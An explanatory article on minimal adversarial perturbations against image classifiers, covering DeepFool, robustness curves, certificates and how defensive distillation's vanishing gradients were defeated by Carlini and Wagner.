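# Minimal adversarial perturbations against image classifiers and the reliable testing of defences

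## What a minimal adversarial perturbation is and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "ostrich". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training fits to labelled pictures. They do well on ordinary photographs, but somebody who knows the network can usually take a picture that it labels correctly, change the pixels by amounts too small to notice, and get a wrong label. The changed picture is an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original is the perturbation. The size of the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label measures how robust the network is on that picture.

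An attack is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples, and a defence is a way of building or training a classifier so that small perturbations no longer make it misclassify images. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that most papers proposing a defence are soon shown to be wrong, and they attributed much of this to the difficulty of testing.

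### The discovery in 2013

People were deliberately evading classifiers long before anyone tried it on deep networks. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, the early work dealt with linear classifiers and used spam filtering as its main example. By the early 2010s, many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade, but two papers from 2013 gave evidence against this.

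Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, reposted in 2017), approached the question from computer security. Their attack starts from an input that the classifier scores as malicious and moves it step by step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If a step goes beyond a set maximum distance from the starting point, the attack pulls the input back to that distance. They first tested it on handwritten digits, against a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. The attack turned a "3" into an image that was classified as a "7" although it looked only faintly like one. They then attacked detectors of malicious PDF files that counted keywords in the file. Keywords are easy to add to a PDF but hard to remove, so the attack only added them. Five to ten additions were almost always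 enough to get past the linear detector.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, worked on deep networks for images. They asked for the closest image to x that the network would give some chosen wrong label t, which makes theirs a targeted attack. Solving this exactly is hard, so they replaced it with an easier problem:

minimise c · ‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t) over δ, keeping every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

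Here δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖ its size. The loss is small when the network confidently assigns label t, and the constant c sets how heavily size is penalised. For each value of c they ran box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients and respects limits on each variable. They then searched for the value of c at which the result only just received label t. (They describe this as seeking the minimum c, but since a larger c penalises size more, the closest adversarial example should go with the largest c that still succeeds.) The loss of a neural network has many local minima, so the method finds a close adversarial example but not necessarily the closest.

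The method worked on every network and image tested. On AlexNet, the best-known image network of the time, the average distortion (the root-mean-square change per pixel) over 64 images was 0.0065. On a small digit network, adversarial perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images. So the direction of the change mattered far more than its size. Some of the perturbed images also fooled networks trained separately, with other settings or on other data.

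### Scores, gradients and norms

A digital image is a list of d numbers, each usually stored as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers divide these numbers by 255, so that an image becomes a point x in the box [0, 1]ᵈ. An adversarial example must also lie in this box to be a valid image.

Given x, the network computes one raw score per class, the logit zⱼ(x) for class j, and the class with the largest logit is its answer. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

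pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

The cross-entropy loss is −log pₖ, where k is the true class. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the loss is 0.14 if the first class is the true one. The loss is near zero when the network gives the true class a probability close to 1, and becomes large as that probability falls towards 0.

Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss, while a gradient-based attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels. The attack therefore needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient is a list of d slopes, one per pixel, that measure how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. One backward pass through the network computes all of them. An attack that uses gradients or other internals of the model is called a white-box attack, and one that uses only the model's outputs is called a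 black-box attack.

The size of a perturbation depends on how one measures it. Four measures are in common use, all going by the name of ℓp norms. Take a perturbation of three pixels, δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4):

- ℓ0 counts the changed pixels, which gives 2. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling δ does not double it.)
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes, which gives 0.7.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares, which gives 0.5.
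- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, which gives 0.4.

The choice of norm affects how a perturbation looks. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, computed adversarial perturbations of one photograph under several ℓ_p norms. The perturbation was concentrated in a few pixels when p was near 1 and spread over the whole image as p grew.

### Two attack problems and one curve

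The two papers of 2013 posed different problems, and attacks still divide along this line. Biggio and colleagues fixed a distance and looked for the worst point within it. In the notation now usual for images, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, also use in substance, a fixed-budget attack tries to

maximise L(x + δ, k) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

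The perturbation budget is ε. The attack aims for a wrong label, but labels change in jumps and give no useful gradient, so it uses a smooth loss L as a substitute. Any misclassified point within the budget counts as a success, however close it is to the limit.

Szegedy and colleagues let the distance itself be the unknown. Without their restriction to a chosen label, a minimum-norm attack tries to

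minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to argmaxⱼ zⱼ(x + δ) ≠ k and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

where argmaxⱼ picks the class with the largest logit. Call the smallest such distance r(x). If the network already gets x wrong, r(x) is 0.

The minimum distances contain the answer to every fixed-budget question. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test images on which no perturbation within ε succeeds, so over N test images

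ρ(ε) = (number of images with r(x) > ε) / N

The robustness–perturbation curve plots robust accuracy against ε. Suppose five test images have minimum distances of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.1. Accuracy without any attack is 80%, because the network already misclassifies the first image. Robust accuracy is 60% at ε = 0.4, 20% at ε = 0.5 and zero from ε = 1.1 on. A fixed-budget attack gives one point on this curve per run, whereas running a minimum-norm attack once on each image gives the whole curve.

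The area under the curve equals the average minimum distance, 0.48 in the example. This connects two definitions of robustness that Carlini and colleagues list, the worst loss within a given budget and the average (or median) distance to the nearest adversarial example. They advise extending the curve to the budget at which the attack succeeds on every image. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) add that the curves of two models can cross, in which case the choice of ε determines which model ranks higher.

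### The linear case

For one kind of classifier the minimum-norm problem has an exact answer. A linear classifier for two classes computes

f(x) = w·x + b

which is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and picks the class by the sign of the result. The points where f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary, which is flat. The absolute value of f(x) is the margin. To reach the boundary, a perturbation has to shift the score by the whole margin, so w·δ must be as large as |f(x)| in absolute value. Hölder's inequality limits the shift that a perturbation of a given size can cause:

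|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖ₛ · ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/s = 1

The norm with exponent s is the dual of the norm with exponent p. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. Dividing through gives the lower bound that *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) derives in the same way:

‖δ‖ₚ ≥ |f(x)| / ‖w‖ₛ

Franceschi and colleagues prove that the bound is exact by expanding a ball around x until it touches the boundary. Under ℓ∞ the ball is a cube and a corner touches first, so every pixel changes by the same amount. Under ℓ1 the ball is a diamond and a tip touches first, so only one pixel changes.

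Take two pixels with weights (3, 4) and a point with f(x) = 10, and leave the valid pixel range aside:

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of the weights | Distance to the boundary | Perturbation that gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 10/5 = 2 | (−1.2, −1.6) |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | (−1.43, −1.43) |
| ℓ1 | larger of 3 and 4 = 4 | 10/4 = 2.5 | (0, −2.5) |

Each perturbation lowers the score by 10 (up to rounding). The point and the boundary are the same in all three rows, so a distance is meaningful only if the norm is specified. A neural network has a curved boundary, but close to x the gradient of its score can be used in place of w. DeepFool, an attack from 2015, finds small perturbations by taking the linear step repeatedly.

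The linear case also explains why random noise has so little effect. Only the component of δ along w changes the score, and in high dimensions a random direction barely aligns with w. Franceschi and colleagues show that random noise must be larger than the minimal perturbation in ℓ2 norm by a factor of order √d to change the classification. For a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, that factor is about 55. They find that the same estimate works well for deep networks, because these networks' decision boundaries are nearly flat near natural images.

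A tiny change to each pixel can shift a classifier's score a long way because there are many pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, change every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the score. In a linear model with n pixel values and an average absolute weight of m, the score rises by ε · m · n, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε however large n is. With ε = 0.03 and m = 0.01, the score shifts by 0.24 for a grey image of 28 × 28 pixels and by 45 for a colour image of 224 × 224. These figures assume that the average weight stays the same as the image grows. If the weights shrink so that their Euclidean length stays constant, the shift grows with √n, which here means about fourteenfold instead of 192-fold.

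Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean digits and 99% after a worst-case change of 0.25 to each pixel. A classifier can therefore be vulnerable in this way without being deep or nonlinear, although researchers had previously attributed the vulnerability to those properties. Applying the same idea to neural networks gives the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack.

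### What a failed attack proves

Anyone can confirm an adversarial example by running the network on the image. But when an attack finds nothing, we can't tell from that result whether no adversarial example exists within the budget or the search missed it. Random sampling does not help much either. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion.

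A successful attack returns a distance d(x) that is at least r(x). The measured curve therefore lies on or above the true one, and measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. If a paper reports 60% robust accuracy, its attacks broke 40% of the test images (counting those misclassified before any attack) and failed on the other 60%. Better attacks might break some of those remaining images. The "minimum" distortions of Szegedy and colleagues are also upper bounds.

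A classifier can look robust because the attack on it is weak, as early work on PDF malware showed. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a PDF malware detector in 2013 and attacked it themselves. *Wild Patterns* recounts that only 0.025% of the malicious files got past a nonlinear version under their most aggressive attack, and that they could not rigorously explain this robustness. They later showed that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable, using a gradient attack from a paper they had co-written with Biggio and colleagues. In that paper's own PDF experiments, neural networks at first looked much more robust than support vector machines. Biggio and colleagues traced this to the networks' scoring function, which was so flat far from the boundary that the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the file towards regions full of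 legitimate files, the attack succeeded far more often.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing an attack by running it on a modified version of the defence that is certain to have adversarial examples. If the attack fails to find them, its failure on the original defence is weak evidence of robustness. Finding them does not prove the original defence robust.

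Only a mathematical proof, usually called a certificate, bounds robustness from below. Szegedy and colleagues already had a simple one. Each layer of a network can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most some factor, and the product of these factors limits how far the output can move for a perturbation of a given size. If that is too little to close the gap between the top two logits, no perturbation of that size can change the predicted class. But such limits are loose. The eight factors that Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet run from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. Even if the top logit led by 10, that would certify an ℓ2 distance of less than 0.00001. Szegedy and colleagues point out that although a small bound rules out adversarial examples, a large one does not show that they exist.

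Tighter certificates use more of the network's structure. Networks built from ReLU units, which keep positive values and set negative ones to zero, are exactly linear within small regions of the input space. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) applies the linear formula inside the region that contains x. If the resulting distance is no greater than the distance to the edge of the region, it is the exact minimum. Otherwise, the distance to the edge is a certified lower bound.

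Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. Suppose that at some budget a certificate covers 40 of 100 test images and the best attack breaks 35 others. True robust accuracy is then between 40% and 65%, with 25 images undecided. Most defences have no useful certificate, so only the upper bound is available. Carlini and colleagues note that proofs often required too much computation even for networks of modest size, and that a proof covers only the particular images it was computed for, not new images the network will meet.

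### Datasets, budgets and the human eye

Most of the experiments use three public collections of images. The budgets in the table are conventions that grew up with them.

| Dataset | Contents | Numbers per image | Customary ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 28 × 28, grey, 10 classes | 784 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs, 32 × 32, 10 classes | 3,072 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 |
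| ImageNet | photographs in 1,000 classes, usually cropped to 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 |

On CIFAR-10 each colour value may move by up to eight of its 255 brightness steps. The usual ℓ2 budget there is 0.5, or a little over two steps per value if the change is spread evenly. The per-value limit on MNIST is about ten times as large as on CIFAR-10 because MNIST images are nearly black and white. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that each pixel records "ink" or "no ink", and people read the digits without difficulty after changes of 0.25. On ImageNet the same researchers used 0.007, which for their network matched the smallest step of an 8-bit image.

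These numbers are not based on measurements of human sight. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake while still resembling a valid input to a human. Nobody has a formula for that resemblance, so researchers use the norm instead and assume that a small enough change doesn't alter the true class. This assumption fails when the budget is too large. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, for example, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than a constant guess.

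Even within the usual budgets, the norm of a perturbation only roughly matches how visible it is. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values, some of them by a lot, but nobody would notice, while a pattern with a much smaller norm can stand out against a clear sky. Real attackers also have no reason to stay within a norm budget, since they can rotate an image or stick something on the object. Carlini and colleagues call ℓp budgets a highly limited model of real threats but recommend them because they are precise enough to test. They argue that a classifier that fails against small ℓp perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, though one that withstands them may still fail on a rotated picture.

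## DeepFool: reaching the nearest decision boundary by linear approximation

By 2015 researchers had two main methods for finding adversarial examples in deep networks, but neither was well suited to measuring robustness. The L-BFGS method of Szegedy and colleagues found small perturbations but took from a few seconds to about a minute per image. The fast gradient sign method was quick, but its perturbations were far larger than necessary. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) wanted an attack accurate enough to measure robustness and fast enough to run on ImageNet. Their attack approximates the network as linear around the current point, applies the exact solution for linear classifiers, and repeats from the resulting point.

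### The update for two classes

Suppose the network chooses between two classes by the sign of a single score f(x). Near the current point xᵢ, the score after a small change δ is roughly f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ)·δ, where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The shortest δ that brings this approximation to zero is

δᵢ = −( f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂² ) · ∇f(xᵢ)

The step δᵢ is the linear step from the previous section with the gradient in place of the weights w. DeepFool adds δᵢ to the image, computes a new score and gradient, and repeats until the label changes. The final perturbation is the sum of all the steps. The formula fixes the length of each step, so DeepFool has no step size to tune.

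The steps often converge to a point on the boundary, where the score is zero and the two classes are tied. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the final perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02, to push the image across. They point out that for two classes the procedure is a form of Newton's method, a standard way to find where a function equals zero.

### Two iterations by hand

Take an "image" with two pixels, u and v, and the score f(u, v) = u² + 2v. The decision boundary is the parabola v = −u²/2, and the gradient at any point is (2u, 2). Start at (1, 1.5) and leave the valid pixel range aside:

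| Iteration | Point | Score f | Gradient | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1.5) | 4 | (2, 2) | −4/8 · (2, 2) = (−1, −1) |
| 2 | (0, 0.5) | 1 | (0, 2) | −1/4 · (0, 2) = (0, −0.5) |
| end | (0, 0) | 0 | | |

The first step falls short of the real boundary because the boundary curves away from the linear approximation. The second step lands exactly on the real boundary. The total perturbation is (−1, −1.5), and stretching it by 2% moves the point to (−0.02, −0.03), where the score is about −0.06 and the label has changed.

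This perturbation has length 1.84. The boundary point nearest to the start is about (0.39, −0.08), at a distance of 1.69, so DeepFool's perturbation is about 9% too long. The error comes from the second iteration, which moves straight down from (0, 0.5). This is the shortest way to the boundary from (0, 0.5), but not from the starting point (1, 1.5), which the update formula no longer contains.

### More than two classes, and other norms

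With many classes, the region in which a linear classifier answers k is a polyhedron, with at most one flat face for each rival class. The nearest adversarial example lies on the nearest face. DeepFool approximates the network's curved region by such a polyhedron at every iteration. For each rival class j it computes

gⱼ = zₖ(xᵢ) − zⱼ(xᵢ) and wⱼ = ∇zⱼ(xᵢ) − ∇zₖ(xᵢ)

where k is the label of the original image, gⱼ is the number of logits by which class j trails, and wⱼ is the direction in which it catches up fastest. The estimated distance to the boundary with class j is gⱼ / ‖wⱼ‖₂. DeepFool picks the class l with the smallest estimate and takes the step

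δᵢ = ( gₗ / ‖wₗ‖₂² ) · wₗ

The nearest boundary is not always the one with the second-highest-scoring class. Suppose class A trails the current class by 2, with ‖w‖₂ = 4, and class B trails by only 1, with ‖w‖₂ = 1. The estimated distance to the boundary is 2/4 = 0.5 for A and 1/1 = 1 for B, so DeepFool moves towards A. It chooses again at each iteration.

According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), DeepFool cannot perform targeted attacks. It also computes a separate gradient for each rival class, which requires a lot of computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The CleverHans version lets the user limit the number of classes tested and the number of iterations.

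For another ℓp norm, DeepFool measures the distance to each boundary with the dual norm of wⱼ and takes the step that is shortest in the new norm. Under ℓ∞ the estimated distance is gⱼ / ‖wⱼ‖₁ and the step is

δᵢ = ( gₗ / ‖wₗ‖₁ ) · sign(wₗ)

### The experiments of 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested six networks, two on each of the three standard datasets. For each test image, they divided the ℓ2 length of the perturbation by that of the image, and averaged the ratios. The table gives this average relative perturbation, with the time per image in brackets.

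| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) | 1.0 (20 ms) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) | 0.39 (10 ms) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) | 0.12 (180 ms) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) | 0.13 (50 ms) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | – | 0.035 (50 ms) |
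| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | – | 0.047 (80 ms) |

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations and was more than 30 times as fast as L-BFGS. The ImageNet times were measured on a graphics card and the others on a 2015 laptop. DeepFool's perturbations were also between 4% and 23% smaller than those of L-BFGS. On GoogLeNet, a perturbation with about 1/500 of the image's norm was enough, on average, to change the predicted label.

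The gap between DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method is smaller than it looks. The fast gradient sign method applies one ε to all images, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set it to the smallest value that fooled the network on 90% of them, so images that needed only a tiny change received the same ε as difficult ones. The method also changes every pixel by the same amount, which is efficient under ℓ∞ but wasteful under ℓ2. When they repeated the comparison under ℓ∞ on the four smaller networks, DeepFool's perturbations were smaller by a factor of two to three, compared with 3.5 to 5 under ℓ2.

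The DeepFool paper also reports the effect of training on adversarial examples. Each of the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks was trained for five more passes over the training set, using only perturbed images. With DeepFool's images, robustness rose by about 50% on the MNIST networks and 40% on Network in Network. With images from the fast gradient sign method, robustness sometimes fell. Accuracy on clean images followed the same pattern. Network in Network's test error fell from 11.5% to 11.2% after training on DeepFool's images, but rose to 21.2% after training on the fast gradient sign images.

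Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the fast gradient sign perturbations were too large. To check this, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by 2 and by 3 before training, and the resulting networks were less robust than those trained on the original perturbations. On MNIST, a magnified perturbation can turn a "1" into something that looks like a "7", so the network learns from a wrong label. The experiment supports their explanation, but the reported gains in robustness are less certain because they were measured with DeepFool, the same attack that had produced the training images. The improvement might have been smaller under a stronger attack.

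Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. also trained Network in Network on fast gradient sign images at a lower learning rate and tracked its robustness with both DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method. The fast gradient sign method overstated the benefit of the training and missed a loss of robustness after the first pass through the training data. They concluded that testing a network with an inaccurate attack can give misleading results. Later work showed that this can also happen with DeepFool.

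### Why the perturbation is not minimal

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described the algorithm as greedy and did not guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation, though they believed its results were good approximations. Eight years later, in *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) checked DeepFool's output against two properties that a minimal ℓ2 perturbation must have.

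A minimal perturbation ends on the boundary, so shortening it even slightly should restore the original label. When researchers shrank DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18, a common image network, the success rate dropped sharply only when they were cut to about 90% of their original length. DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point it reaches, which may lie well past the boundary, and doesn't then move back toward it.

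A minimal perturbation also meets the boundary at a right angle, because otherwise moving its end point along the boundary could shorten it. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at its end should therefore be 1. It is 0.83 in the worked example. On CIFAR-10 networks, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured 0.89 for the small LeNet, but only 0.14 for the ResNet-18 and 0.21 for WideResNet-28-10, a larger residual network. A cosine of 0.14 means an angle of 82 degrees with the gradient, so the perturbation is almost parallel to the boundary.

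They also proved that DeepFool converges to the boundary if the boundary is close enough and the gradient neither gets too small nor changes too fast. The proof does not cover the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at the boundary. Their own attack corrects this angle by keeping only the part of the perturbation that lies along the gradient once it reaches the boundary, and then running DeepFool again. On one CIFAR-10 network, this cut the median distance from 0.15 to 0.10 but raised the number of gradient computations from 14 to 32. Shortening the perturbation without changing its direction reduces the distance by about 10%, so most of the excess probably comes from the wrong direction.

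Pixel limits are another source of error. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, point out that DeepFool computes each step as if pixels could take any value, then clips the image to the valid range. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, and clipping discards any part of a step that would make them darker, so the image falls short of the target boundary. The shortest valid step would change other pixels more. Their FAB attack accounts for these limits when computing each step and also pulls the step back towards the original image.

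### How far DeepFool lies from the best known distances

The true minimum is unknown for most networks, so researchers compare DeepFool with the best of the later attacks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report these median ℓ2 distances:

| Network | DeepFool | Smallest median among the attacks tested | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 2.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.31 | 0.09 | 3.4 |
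| ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples, ImageNet | 1.36 | 0.80 | 1.7 |
| Robustly trained network, MNIST | 5.31 | 1.26 | 4.2 |

Their own attack produced the smallest median in the first three rows, but attacks by other groups reached 0.10 on both ordinarily trained networks, so the gap doesn't depend on their attack. DeepFool also failed outright on 6.6% of images on the MNIST network.

Croce and Hein measured how much such gaps inflate robust accuracy. They ran several attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five budgets each, which gives 30 cases per norm. Under ℓ2, DeepFool's estimate of robust accuracy was on average 20.7 percentage points higher than the best attack's, and 91.4 points higher in the worst case. Under ℓ∞, the average difference was 14.6 points and the largest was 78.1. A network with almost no robustness at some budget can therefore appear almost fully robust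 when tested only with DeepFool.

The largest comparison is *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which tested 102 attack implementations. An attack scores 100% if it matches, on every image, the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the better of the two DeepFool versions listed among the worst performers scored 40.6%, while the leading attack, DDN, scored 92.9%. However, DeepFool's original code used only about 28 forward and backward passes per image on an undefended network, compared with about 2,000 for DDN. More computation does not necessarily help DeepFool, since the version in the ART library used 2,000 passes on the same network and scored lower than the original code (47.9% against 67.2%).

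### Robustness figures that rest on DeepFool

A DeepFool distance, like any attack's result, is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest decision boundary. The small distances found in 2015 therefore show that the ImageNet networks were fragile, but a large distance may only mean that DeepFool missed a smaller perturbation.

DeepFool's comparisons between networks are unreliable because the factor by which it overestimates distances varies a great deal. In the two ResNet-50 rows, training on adversarial examples made the network 4.4 times as robust by DeepFool's medians (1.36 against 0.31) but almost nine times as robust by the smallest medians (0.80 against 0.09), so DeepFool understated the benefit of the defence. It can also overstate a defence's benefit. In the tests of Cinà and colleagues, the original code scored only 1.2% on a network whose defence obfuscates its gradients, which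 means its distances there were far above the best ones.

This matters for studies that use DeepFool to measure distance to the decision boundary. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tracked the average distance from images to the boundary during training. They treated DeepFool's distance as the true one, although they acknowledged that it is an upper bound. Where DeepFool failed, they added random noise to the image and tried again. After an initial jump, the average distance shrank as training went on, even while test error was still falling, and it shrank much less under adversarial training. The trend appeared on three datasets and with several architectures. Its size is less certain, because training can change the boundary's curvature and therefore DeepFool's error. If the boundary becomes more curved, the real distance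 may shrink faster than the measured one. Repeating the measurement on saved copies of the networks with a more accurate attack would show how much of the trend is real.

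## Defensive distillation and the Carlini–Wagner attack that broke it

Defensive distillation is a method of training a network to resist adversarial examples. When it appeared in 2015, it cut the success rate of an existing attack on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45%. Within a year, Carlini and Wagner had found adversarial examples for every image they tried on networks trained this way. The training had greatly enlarged the networks' logits, which made earlier attacks fail, but adversarial examples still existed close to the original images.

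### Training at a high temperature

Researchers first used distillation to make a small network reproduce the output of a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept the second network the same size as the first and used the procedure as a defence. It relies on a softmax with an additional constant T, called the temperature:

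pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal. At T = 100, the logits 5, 3 and 1 give 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 instead of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network on the true labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Run this network on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities, which are called soft labels.
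3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Deploy the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

A badly written 7 might get a soft label of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", whereas its ordinary label is "7". Papernot and colleagues argued that this extra information stops the network from fitting individual training images too tightly, so its output changes more slowly around each image. They also showed that, for fixed logits, the gradients of the probabilities shrink as T rises. They expected the trained weights to preserve this low sensitivity after T went back to 1, though they said this needed further analysis.

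### The saliency map attack

To test the defence, they used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA, which several of the same researchers had described in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). It is a targeted ℓ0 attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. At each iteration it computes the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every class's output with respect to every pixel. For each pair of pixels it then adds up two quantities:

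- α, the effect of brightening both pixels on the output for the target class
- β, their combined effect on the outputs for all the other classes

The attack chooses the pixel pair with the largest −αβ among those with α > 0 and β < 0. It sets both pixels to full brightness and repeats until the network gives the target label or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

The attack works with pairs because few single pixels meet both conditions. In the original paper's example, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target class and 0.1 for the other classes combined, while a second has −0.5 and −6. Each pixel fails one condition, but together they meet both, with α = 4.5 and β = −5.9. On an ordinary MNIST network, the attack reached its target 97.10% of the time, and successful attacks changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average.

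Papernot and colleagues attacked 100 images from each dataset, targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn and changing at most 112 values per image. The table shows the share of these 900 attempts per dataset that succeeded.

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91.00% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67.00% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
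| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and colleagues also estimated how many pixels an attacker had to change, and on MNIST the average rose from 1.55% of the image to 14.08%. But the attack stops at 112 pixels, which is 14.29% of an MNIST image, so the 14.08% figure probably reflects this limit more than the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

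A second attack seemed to confirm the result. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) ran the fast gradient sign method on all 10,000 MNIST test images with ε = 0.3. The attack had a success rate of 88.03% on the ordinary network and below 1.5% on a network distilled at T = 100.

Papernot and colleagues had mentioned in their 2015 paper that other attacks might still work, but they considered the existing attacks approximately optimal for any model and saw no clear way for an attacker who knew about the defence to adapt.

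### Why the gradients disappeared

During training at T = 100, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network needs logits of 500, 300 and 100 to produce probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At deployment, the logits stay the same but are no longer divided by 100, so the second class has a probability of about exp(−200), or 10⁻⁸⁷. The 32-bit numbers used in these experiments cannot represent positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores probabilities of exactly 1, 0 and 0.

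The gradient of a probability is

∇pⱼ = pⱼ · (∇zⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢ∇zᵢ)

With probabilities of 1, 0 and 0, this gradient is zero for every class, because the two terms in the bracket are equal for the first class and the factor pⱼ is zero for the others. An attack that follows these gradients has no direction to move in, however close the decision boundary is.

Measurements fit this account. On MNIST, the absolute values of an image's logits added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and to 482, 83 times as much, for one distilled at T = 100. On CIFAR-10, Papernot and colleagues had found that the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images at T = 100, compared with 8 without distillation. They took this as evidence that the network had become smoother around the images.

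The temperature at deployment cannot affect robustness. Dividing all logits by the same positive number never changes which one is largest, so the decision boundary and every minimum distance r(x) stay the same. An attacker can therefore compute useful gradients at the training temperature and use the resulting image against the deployed network.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, adapted the saliency map attack to distilled networks. They divided the logits by T before the softmax and took the gradients of the resulting probabilities. They also ranked pixels by α − β instead of the product and changed one pixel at a time. On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, this attack reached its target 96.4% of the time and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, though they warn that this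 comparison is not entirely fair because they designed the changes for distilled networks.

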